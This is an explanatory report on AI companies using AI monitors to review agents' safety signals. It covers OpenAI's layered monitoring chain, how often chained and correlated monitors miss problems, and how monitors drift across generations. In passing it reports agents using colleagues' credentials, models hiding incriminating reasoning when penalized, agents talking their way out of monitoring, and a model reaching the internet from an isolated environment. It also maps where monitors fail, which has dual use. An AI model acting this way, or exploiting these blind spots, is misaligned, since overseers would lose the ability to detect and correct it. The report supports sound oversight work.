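# Machine-only review of AI safety signals, and when a person should be required to look

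## How machines review an AI system's safety signals

AI companies now use AI models to monitor other AI models. Much of the need comes from agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by running code, opening files and calling other software, often for hours with nobody watching. Developers want to know if an agent exceeds its permissions, misleads the person it works for or breaks something by accident, so they use software to examine what it did and raise a warning if something looks wrong. At some companies, other software then reviews the warnings and selects which ones a person will see.

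A *safety signal* is any output that bears on whether an AI system is behaving safely, such as an alert, a risk score, a test result or a user complaint. A *monitor* examines the system's behaviour and produces such signals. It can be a fixed rule or a classifier (a small program that sorts inputs into categories), but it is often a language model. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already run such monitors during training, testing and deployment. Review is *machine-only* when software alone decides what a signal means and what happens in response.

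OpenAI reviews its own agents in five stages. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which the company published on 29 October 2026, lists them as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and then human responders. (Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the developer intends.) Two press accounts, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (in Spanish), describe how the stages fit together.

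### One warning, from the action to the response

Suppose an agent working on OpenAI's internal code cannot finish its task with the access it has, finds a colleague's login, and uses it. This case is invented, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions audits that found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks.

Every later stage of review depends on the record of what the agent did: its messages, the commands it ran, and usually the reasoning it wrote down. If someone alters that record, the later stages review a false account. In September 2026 OpenAI therefore recommended that developers keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported.

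How much a monitor can learn from the record depends on the agent as well as the monitor. Researchers call this property *monitorability*, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines it as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that many current models produce while working towards an answer. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves the plan out. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for studying the risks of advanced AI, worked with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). The paper describes monitoring the chain of thought as promising but says it may be fragile and, like every other known method, misses some misbehaviour.

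Later measurements support both parts of that claim. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the reasoning outperform those that see only the actions, and that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. But monitorability can fall from one model to the next. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong forum post, quotes OpenAI describing such a fall in GPT-6 Astra, one of its most capable models. The company wrote that if the trend continued, it would probably soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many forms of misbehaviour with its current monitors.

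The record then goes to the monitors. For much of OpenAI's traffic, the first monitors are activation probes, which are classifiers that detect worrying patterns in the numbers the model computes while it produces text. They need little compute, and OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also put probes in front of a language model, though to catch misuse by customers rather than misbehaviour by the AI.

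OpenAI sends internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, straight to the model-based reviewer, so the probes would never check the agent with the borrowed login. It does the same with traffic from frontier reinforcement learning, the reward-driven training of its most advanced models. The reviewer is a language model that examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised action or attempts to manipulate a test. On Codex traffic, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more.

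If the reviewer flags the login, an investigative agent takes the case. It can read the first agent's whole history, check what the task was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security cases, where someone may have to intervene, and alignment cases, where the behaviour deserves study even if it poses no immediate danger.

Passing a case to a reviewer with more information or more authority is called *escalation*. So far, each step has added information, but no person has reviewed the case. Sensitive work, which includes internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning, gets one more automated check. It compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, system telemetry and earlier incidents. This evidence could matter a good deal here, since a server's log may show the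 connection regardless of what the agent wrote about it. The automated security investigator then uses the evidence to determine whether to alert a person.

How quickly an alert reaches staff depends on its severity rating. Only OpenAI's highest level, P0, pages the Security team immediately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). High-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, but only where OpenAI has turned paging on, and false alarms have kept the company from doing so everywhere. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Alerts from other traffic wait for working hours, and OpenAI has turned paging off for internal Codex traffic. In the example, every stage can therefore work as intended without anyone being paged.

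When an alert gets through, the responder can review the evidence, inspect the affected systems and contain the damage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described a rule that OpenAI set in August for likely violations of critical security boundaries. Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Some critical alerts already pause a workload automatically, and OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would do so whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Once someone orders a stop, the company's "Control Room" system can cut off a research workload's further output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November policy statement.

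OpenAI treats customers' use of its most capable models differently. Its monitors cover some of this use but do not routinely escalate flagged cases to the company's human reviewers, so OpenAI's own review is ordinarily machine-only. Where the software supports it, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

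### What the filters lose

A reviewer can miss a real problem or raise a *false alarm* by flagging harmless behaviour. Its *miss rate* is the share of real problems it fails to flag. Putting reviewers in a row reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and some invented figures illustrate by how much.

In ten million sessions containing 100 real problems, a monitor that misses 10 per cent of real problems and flags one per cent of harmless sessions would pass on 90 real cases along with about 100,000 false alarms. Few teams could read that many. Adding a reviewer with the same error rates on the cases it receives would reduce them to 81 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms, which a team can read, but would raise the number of missed problems from 10 to 19. If a case is dropped as soon as any stage clears it, adding another filter can never reduce the number of missed problems.

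The handling of cleared cases therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI forwards a random 5 per cent of the traffic that its probes do not flag, because it is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. This check is sensible, and it is more likely to catch behaviour that recurs. If the probes cannot detect some behaviour and it occurs once, the sample has a 5 per cent chance of including it. If it occurs 45 times, the chance of including at least one instance is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90 per cent.

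However, the 5 per cent sample goes to the model-based reviewer, not to a person. It can expose the probes' failures only where the reviewer does not make the same mistake, and similar systems tend to make *correlated errors*, which fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would.

OpenAI also tests the chain by auditing current internal traffic and by running the monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors built on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two sibling models, though the company concedes that part of the advantage came from instructions it had optimised for Sol. OpenAI published no numerical detection rates with its October description, so outsiders cannot replace the invented figures with real ones.

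### Closed loops and human witnesses

Machine-only review is most worrying when it also forms a closed loop, although closed loops are usually a good thing in engineering. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and adjusts the heating. It does better than a heater on a timer because its thermometer takes a reading from the room. If the thermostat instead relied on its own estimate of how warm the room should be by now, the loop would still run, but the display could show 20 degrees even when the room was cold enough for the pipes to freeze.

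A safety review is a *closed loop*, in the bad sense, if nobody checks its results against anything except other outputs of the same process. A machine-only review can avoid this by using an outside reference, such as OpenAI's network logs, which record what an agent did but not whether it was acceptable. A review that includes people can still be a closed loop if they read only the summary that the last model wrote. Reports from employees are another outside reference. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its monitor had flagged everything its staff had independently reported, which is somewhat reassuring, but staff can only report what they notice.

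A person who supplies the missing reference might be called a *human witness*. This is not an established term, and its requirements are stricter than those of the familiar "human in the loop". A witness sees the underlying evidence, can judge it independently of the machine's verdict, and has the power to stop the action or escalate it. Someone who gets only a risk score and a "confirm" button has that power but can't see the evidence or judge it independently. OpenAI's responders can access the evidence and halt a workload. It is harder to tell from outside whether they judge independently, since an automated investigator has already framed the case by the time they open it.

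It also matters when the person looks, and a promise of "human oversight" could refer to any of three arrangements. With *approval*, the action waits until a person agrees to it, which can prevent harm but delays the work. With *review*, a person examines what has already happened, which can limit the damage but cannot reverse some harms, such as a leaked password. With *general supervision*, a person is responsible for the system as a whole, sets its rules and watches the trends, but may never examine an individual case.

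OpenAI's monitoring chain mostly does review. During training it runs asynchronously, so that a run does not have to wait for every investigation to finish. Flags do not change the model's reward, because OpenAI has seen models penalized for incriminating reasoning learn to hide it and continue the misconduct. The company tracks misalignment flags throughout a training run and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause it. Its Safety Advisory Group may review judgements about whether the safeguards are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

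### Why software has to look first

OpenAI's arrangement was simpler in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reviewed the tool use and reasoning in coding sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Over five months, it covered tens of millions of sessions and produced, by OpenAI's count, about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity.

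If "tens of millions" means at least twenty million, the monitor reviews more than 130,000 sessions a day and raises about seven moderate alerts. A few people could read all of those alerts carefully, but no plausible number of people could read all the sessions. The low alert count is hard to interpret on its own, because well-behaved agents and a monitor with a high miss rate would both produce it.

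The load has probably grown since, as by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. The March system waited for a session to end before checking it, but OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for frontier training and internal Codex use. When a model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a responder was working on it three minutes later. No team reading transcripts in order could have matched that speed. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the activity it monitors.

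The gains in speed and coverage came with more automated decisions between a flag and a person. In March, cases the monitor marked as suspicious went to people. By October, a flag from the probes had to pass an automated reviewer, an automated investigator and, for some of the most sensitive work, another automated check before it reached a person, and any of them could close the case. At these volumes, software will have to clear nearly everything without a person involved. That hardly matters for a duplicate warning about a failed test, but it matters more when software concludes that an agent's use of somebody else's login was harmless and that nobody needs to know. Which of these decisions can a machine safely make alone?

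## Why similar reviewers miss the same failures

Letting a machine clear a case alone is safer if another reviewer would catch its mistakes. Suppose two monitors check everything an agent does, either can raise an alarm, and each misses 10 per cent of real problems. If their errors are independent, the second monitor catches nine in ten of the problems the first misses, so both miss only 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1).

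That figure is too optimistic if the monitors tend to miss the same things. When two monitors have the same miss rate, p, the share of problems that both miss is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between their misses. The p² is what independence would give, and the rest is the cost of the overlap. If ρ is 0, the extra term disappears. If ρ is 1, the total comes to p, and the second monitor catches nothing that the first did not.

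If p is 10 per cent and ρ is 0.3, both monitors miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7 per cent, of problems. The second monitor is still well worth having, since it catches almost two-thirds of the problems the first one misses, but anyone who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining risk nearly fourfold. At the same correlation, the underestimate is proportionally larger for better monitors. If each missed only 1 per cent of problems, both would miss about 31 problems in 10,000, but someone who assumed independence would expect them to miss only one.

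The formula applies where a flag from either monitor is enough. In a chain like OpenAI's, where any stage can close a case, overlap slightly reduces the number of problems lost. The two filters that together missed 19 per cent of problems in the earlier example would miss 16.3 per cent at a correlation of 0.3. Overlap is harmful in such a chain when one stage is supposed to check another, as OpenAI's model-based reviewer does when it samples traffic the probes cleared.

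### Hard cases

Two monitors can miss the same problems without any contact between them, because some problems are harder to spot than others. Suppose 10 per cent of problems are hard and each monitor misses 82 per cent of those, while the other 90 per cent are easy and each monitor misses 2 per cent of them. Each monitor then misses 10 per cent of all problems (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02). Even if one monitor's result on a given problem has no influence on the other's, both miss about 6.8 per cent of all problems (0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02²), which corresponds to a correlation of 0.64. If the first monitor misses a problem, it is probably hard, so the second monitor will probably miss it too.

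The idea comes from software engineering. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority of their outputs. For each possible input, they considered the share of all the programs such teams might write that would fail on it, which is a measure of the input's difficulty. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty, meaning how widely difficulty varies between inputs. In the example with the two monitors, the square of the average failure rate is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0576, which add up to the same 6.8 per cent.

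The variance in difficulty is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programs written independently will therefore fail independently only in that case. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) thought it likely that this never happens in practice.

Extra reviewers help less when they tend to miss the same problems. Five monitors with the miss rates above would all miss 3.7 per cent of problems, whereas five independent ones would all miss one problem in 100,000. A majority vote can even do worse than a single monitor. Three of these monitors voting would miss 91 per cent of the hard problems, compared with 82 per cent for one alone. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation figure could describe shared failures, because their probability varies from input to input. The formula is exact for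 two monitors, but larger groups with the same pairwise correlation can fail together at quite different rates.

### Twenty-seven programs

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on real programmers and published the full results in January 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from the same specification, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results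 with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But in 1,255 of the tests, two or more programs failed on the same input. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

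About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program, and in their preliminary analysis every common fault appeared at both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one student recognised only one of the two ways three points in a straight line can form an angle. These mistakes reflected typical gaps in people's understanding of geometry and numerical methods that the students had before the experiment began, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for them.

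Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment did have limits, since the programmers were students, the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and everyone solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they were useless. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to reduce the shared failures.

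### Language models make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same public text, so they may share misconceptions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared errors in the answers of more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, 349 models chose the same wrong answer in 42 per cent of such cases, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

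When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were of similar size. Accurate models' wrong answers also matched more often, even after the researchers allowed for those factors. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

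The 60 per cent figure applies only to cases where both models are wrong. It doesn't measure how common those cases are, so it should not be used as ρ in the formula. Some of the agreement also comes from the questions themselves. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that raw agreement depends on the number of options and how tempting the wrong ones are, so each question needs its own baseline. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong, but it attributed some of the agreement to flaws in the test, which may include incorrect official answers.

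Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that corrects for some of these problems. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, counts only agreement beyond that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement, the researchers take each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, and add up the results. This sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The researchers then average the sums over all the questions. The chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

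For example, if two models each give the right answer an average probability of 70 per cent on questions with four options, their chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.76, then κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A κ of zero means the models agree no more than chance predicts, and a negative κ means they agree less.

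Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, sorted into five bands by accuracy. Within each band, they compared models only across developers, so that one company's reuse of its own work would not distort the result. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend in their preliminary analysis. If the trend holds, a developer that switches to more capable monitors may find that each one misses fewer failures, but that a larger share of those misses are common to all of them and so are the least likely to be found by another AI reviewer.

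### Judges favour models like themselves

A monitor can share errors with the agent it is watching, as well as with other monitors. Goel and colleagues studied this by having nine models judge whether written answers from 39 models were right, without seeing the answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity.

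Accuracy could explain much of that correlation, since an accurate model deserves a high score and will also resemble an accurate judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. In one case, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model from Meta to be right 67 per cent of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

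Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their explanation is that a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. It also cannot properly credit answers to questions it gets wrong itself, so it overrates weaker models and underrates stronger ones.

This matters for monitoring because OpenAI uses its own models to monitor its own agents. If the agent that borrowed a colleague's login did so because it misread its permissions, a monitor that tends to read permissions the same way could examine the full record and miss the mistake, even though the agent had hidden nothing. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Goel and colleagues found a correlation between how similar a model is to its judge and how favourably the judge rates it, but they acknowledge that they did not show that similarity causes the higher ratings. Showing this would require making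 a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good method for that yet.

### How much overlap is too much?

One of the researchers behind the 60 per cent figure has since questioned what it means. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that both 2025 studies compared real models with hypothetical independent ones for which every question was equally hard. They reanalysed the leaderboard data using item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on both the question's difficulty and the test-taker's ability. Most of the excess correlation shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

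Jo and colleagues do not treat this result as a refutation. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a language model, so the method estimates difficulty from the results and counts a question as hard if most models get it wrong. If every model has the same *shared blind spot*, a kind of failure that they all tend to miss, the method will classify the questions in it as difficult and the models as independent. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between them almost disappeared. It returned as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. They concluded that the Hugging Face data contain some real shared structure, which seems to correspond to who built the models, and that the Helm data are inconclusive.

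This dispute hardly matters for estimating how many problems will escape. The two monitors in the hard-case example were independent once difficulty was taken into account, yet they still both missed 6.8 per cent of problems. The dispute matters much more for choosing a remedy. If the record leaves out the crucial fact, the case is hard for any reader, and replacing the model will achieve little. But a different kind of reviewer might find a case easy if it is hard only for models with a certain kind of training.

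*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) offers some evidence on whether models make the same errors because they are similar or because the cases are hard, since it uses human labels to measure difficulty. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

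The difficulty of the pairs, measured by how much people disagreed about them, explains only part of the shared errors. Across three sets of sentences, human disagreement accounted for between about an eighth and a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent voters. The models' errors overlapped heavily even on pairs where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed. So at least some of the pairs these models get wrong are easy for people, which is an argument for adding a person to the review, though people and machines also share some errors.

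Kohli also used the correlation to calculate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). His nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and at the same correlation a panel of any size could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

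Other measurements from 2026 vary widely. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The overlap was greater among the most accurate judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate quantities and reported an average correlation of 0.83 between their errors, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme cases. Its results also fit Eckhardt and Lee's theory closely. On any one question, a model's repeated answers scattered independently around that model's typical error. The errors were correlated across models because different models tended to be wrong about the same questions and in the same direction.

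### From exam questions to monitoring

These studies tested models on exams, sentence pairs, estimates and the grading of answers. These tasks are not much like reading an agent's commands for signs of misconduct, and some of the numbers have no equivalent there. A monitor either flags a case or clears it, so two monitors that both miss a problem have necessarily given the same wrong answer, and Kim's 60 per cent would always be 100. Kohli's and Hossain's correlations are closer to what a developer needs, but they combine every kind of error, while the formula at the start of this section uses only the correlation between misses on real problems.

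Monitors' errors may overlap less than models' errors on an exam. Exam writers include hard questions on purpose, while many real incidents may be blatant. A developer can also set a monitor to flag more cases and accept the false alarms, which isn't possible on a multiple-choice test.

Monitors may share more failures than exam results suggest. If an agent's record leaves out a fact needed to detect a problem, every monitor that relies on the record will miss the problem, however different the monitors are. Exams cannot measure this kind of failure because an exam question normally contains everything needed to answer it.

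It therefore seems reasonable to carry over the general finding that separately built models share many of their errors, but not the particular figures. If two monitors each missed 10 per cent of problems, and their errors were as correlated as those of the judges in these two studies, both would miss between 2.9 per cent (at a correlation of 0.21) and 4.5 per cent (at 0.39) of problems. These percentages only indicate scale, and a developer should not use them as estimates for its own system.

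### What the reviewers have in common

Two reviewers can share training data, a base model, instructions or evidence. Sharing any of these can cause both to miss the same failure, and each calls for a different fix.

Shared training data is the most likely reason that models from different companies make the same mistakes. If a certain kind of misconduct hardly appears in the text and examples that developers use, the resulting monitors may all miss it. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The leaderboard studies could not examine most of the models' training data, and Goel and colleagues describe the cause of the growing similarity as an open question. They did find that the trend was stronger in models with additional training to follow instructions.

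It is easier to study the effect of a shared base model, the underlying model that a developer adapts for several purposes. Kim and colleagues found that, among models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by about 7. A developer that builds its reviewer and investigator on one model should expect them to share many of that model's weaknesses, even if they have different names and tools.

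Shared instructions can mislead even very different models. If the guidance for every monitor says that agents may use any credential they find in the workspace, every monitor that follows it will clear the borrowed login. Kohli reworded the instructions for all nine judges in his experiment, and the correlation between their errors barely moved, which suggests that an unlucky phrase was not causing it. When he asked the judges to reason step by step, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46. But all the judges received the same new wording each time, so the experiment does not show whether giving each judge different instructions would have made their errors less alike.

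Reviewers can also fail together because they read the same evidence. Two monitors that read the same transcript depend on the same account of events, and so does a person who reads only that transcript. For this reason, Zanolini (2026) argues in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that the number of independent sources matters more than the number of votes.

A developer could test which of these causes matters most by changing one at a time on a set of known incidents. If a different model reading the same transcript still misses the borrowed login, but the original model catches it when given the server's log, the problem was missing evidence. If the different model catches it from the transcript alone, the problem was a weakness in the original model.

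### Would monitors from different developers solve the problem?

Using a second monitor from a different company should reduce the overlap in what the two monitors miss. Models from the same company agree more on their wrong answers, and models acting as judges are especially lenient when they score related models. An outside monitor would also be less likely to share the agent's own mistakes.

The available measurements suggest that using judges from different model families would bring only a modest gain. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same family and 0.39 when they came from different families. For two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of problems, that difference would reduce the share that both miss from 4.9 per cent to 4.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1 per cent. Each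 of the three most similar pairs in the study combined judges from different companies, and the closest pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel went from being worth 2.2 independent votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

Hossain and colleagues likewise found strong overlap between accurate judges from different providers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. These results do not rule out a pair of models that complement each other well, but a developer would have to find and test one, because using a monitor from a different company is weak evidence of independence.

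Reviewers that work in different ways can share fewer misses. Popov and Littlewood describe an extension of Eckhardt and Lee's theory in which the teams have to use different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for another. Suppose two monitors each have a hard tenth of problems, of which they miss 82 per cent, and miss 2 per cent of the rest, so that each misses 10 per cent overall. If both have the same hard tenth, 6.8 per cent of problems get past both monitors. If their hard tenths do not overlap, only about 0.4 per cent do, compared with 1 per cent if their misses were independent. Popov and Littlewood thought that such a fortunate arrangement was unlikely in practice.

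Giving reviewers different evidence is a promising way to make them less likely to miss the same failures. A monitor that reads an agent's transcript may miss a borrowed login if the agent never mentions whose login it is, while a simple rule that compares each login with its authorised user would catch it. That rule would not catch an agent that lies to its user without touching any account, but the transcript monitor might. OpenAI also uses different kinds of evidence when it compares transcripts with network logs, although it does this late in the chain and only for some of the most sensitive work. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on the risks of using many similar AI systems, recommends combining human review, rule-based checks and AI judges with meaningfully different training.

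A developer can also measure the overlap directly. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes that judges share. A developer with two monitors can run them on the same known incidents and count how many both miss, which requires no assumption about correlation. The developer should keep those incidents separate from the ones it uses to improve the monitors. Popov and Littlewood warn that some kinds of testing make programs more reliable but also more alike, and two monitors tuned on the same incidents could both become good at catching those and bad at catching everything else.

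It is hard to find enough incidents to measure whether two monitors tend to miss the same failures. With 100 incidents and monitors that each miss 10 per cent, one would expect both to miss the same incident once if their errors were independent and about four times if the correlation were 0.3, and chance could easily hide that difference. For the rarest and most serious failures, the problem may have no statistical solution. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail. Even a good measurement applies only to the versions the developer tested, because an update to either monitor or to the agent can change which problems both monitors miss.

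## How a machine-only loop drifts

Developers update their monitors often, because the agents keep changing and false alarms take up staff time. Any update can cause *drift*, a gradual change in what a monitor flags without a matching change in what is dangerous. Staff would probably notice if a monitor stopped working overnight, but they may not notice if each version misses slightly more than the last, especially if they judge the monitor by figures it produces itself.

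Drift can come from the labels used to train a new monitor, the choice of cases to investigate, the alert thresholds, or training an agent on its monitor's verdicts. Researchers have shown experimentally that training on verdicts can cause harm. The argument for the other three causes rests mostly on arithmetic and inference from related studies.

### A new monitor learns from the old one

Labelling transcripts by hand is slow, so a developer may let its current monitor label them and then train a replacement on those labels. The replacement reproduces the old monitor's verdicts imperfectly. Any problem that the old monitor cleared enters the training data as an example of acceptable behaviour.

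The figures in this example are invented. The original monitor catches 90 per cent of real problems. Each successor catches 95 per cent of the problems its predecessor caught and none of those its predecessor missed. After n replacements, the monitor catches 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ of real problems, or about 54 per cent after ten.

| Monitor | Caught, out of 1,000 real problems | Missed | Agreement with previous monitor on real problems | Share of the original's catches it still makes |
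|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | – | 100% |
| 1st successor | 855 | 145 | 95.5% | 95% |
| 5th successor | 696 | 304 | 96.3% | 77% |
| 10th successor | 539 | 461 | 97.2% | 60% |

Successive monitors agree more as they get worse, because each catches fewer problems for the next to miss. They would agree even more on ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless. Meanwhile, the number of correct alerts falls by 40 per cent. A dashboard that plotted agreement and alert counts would make the monitor look reliable and the agent look as if it were becoming safer.

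The loss would show up in a test on incidents that someone confirmed without relying on the monitor, for example from server logs. Of 200 such incidents, the original monitor would catch about 180 and the tenth successor about 108. If alerts had fallen because the agent became safer, the tenth successor would still catch about 180.

A developer could also keep a copy of the original monitor and run it alongside the latest one. This needs no new labels, and in the example it would show that the latest monitor misses 40 per cent of the problems the original caught. It would reveal nothing about the 100 problems the original missed.

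The example assumes that a successor never catches anything its predecessor missed, which is pessimistic. A newer monitor may use a better base model, and research on *weak-to-strong generalisation* studies how far a strong model can surpass a weaker one that labelled its training data. Let g be the share of its predecessor's misses that each new monitor catches. Then

share caught next = 0.95 × (share caught now) + g × (1 − share caught now)

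If g is 10 per cent, the tenth successor catches 71 per cent of problems, and the catch rate eventually settles at g/(g + 0.05), or 67 per cent. To stay at 90 per cent, each new monitor would have to catch 45 per cent of what the previous one missed. Drift is therefore avoidable even with machine-made labels, but small improvements between versions may not prevent it.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Goel and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues, who found that AI judges are lenient towards models that resemble them. Such a judge would presumably pass on its leniency towards its own kinds of mistake to any monitor it helped to train, though neither study followed a line of monitors through several generations.

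OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines address a related risk of contamination. According to IT之家's Chinese report, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines recommend that developers be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, including generating data and grading other models' work, so that they can undo the effects. The same records would help with a faulty monitor, because a developer that knows which successor models learned from the monitor's labels can retrain them.

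### Misses never become training data

Suppose the developer stops using machine-made labels. Instead, investigators examine every flagged case, establish what happened, and add the result to the training data. This should reduce false alarms, but the monitor can still drift even if every label is correct, because nobody investigates the cases it cleared.

A monitor might flag 1,000 sessions, of which 90 contain real problems and 910 are harmless, and miss another 10 problems. The investigators can supply 910 examples that train the next monitor to flag less, but none of the 10 that would train it to flag more. Each round of retraining makes the monitor better at recognising familiar misconduct and may make it less likely to flag anything else.

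To spot this, the developer can record how each confirmed incident was first found. If a growing share come from employees, customers or network logs, the monitor is falling behind. If the monitor found every known incident, it may be excellent, or the developer may have no other way of finding incidents.

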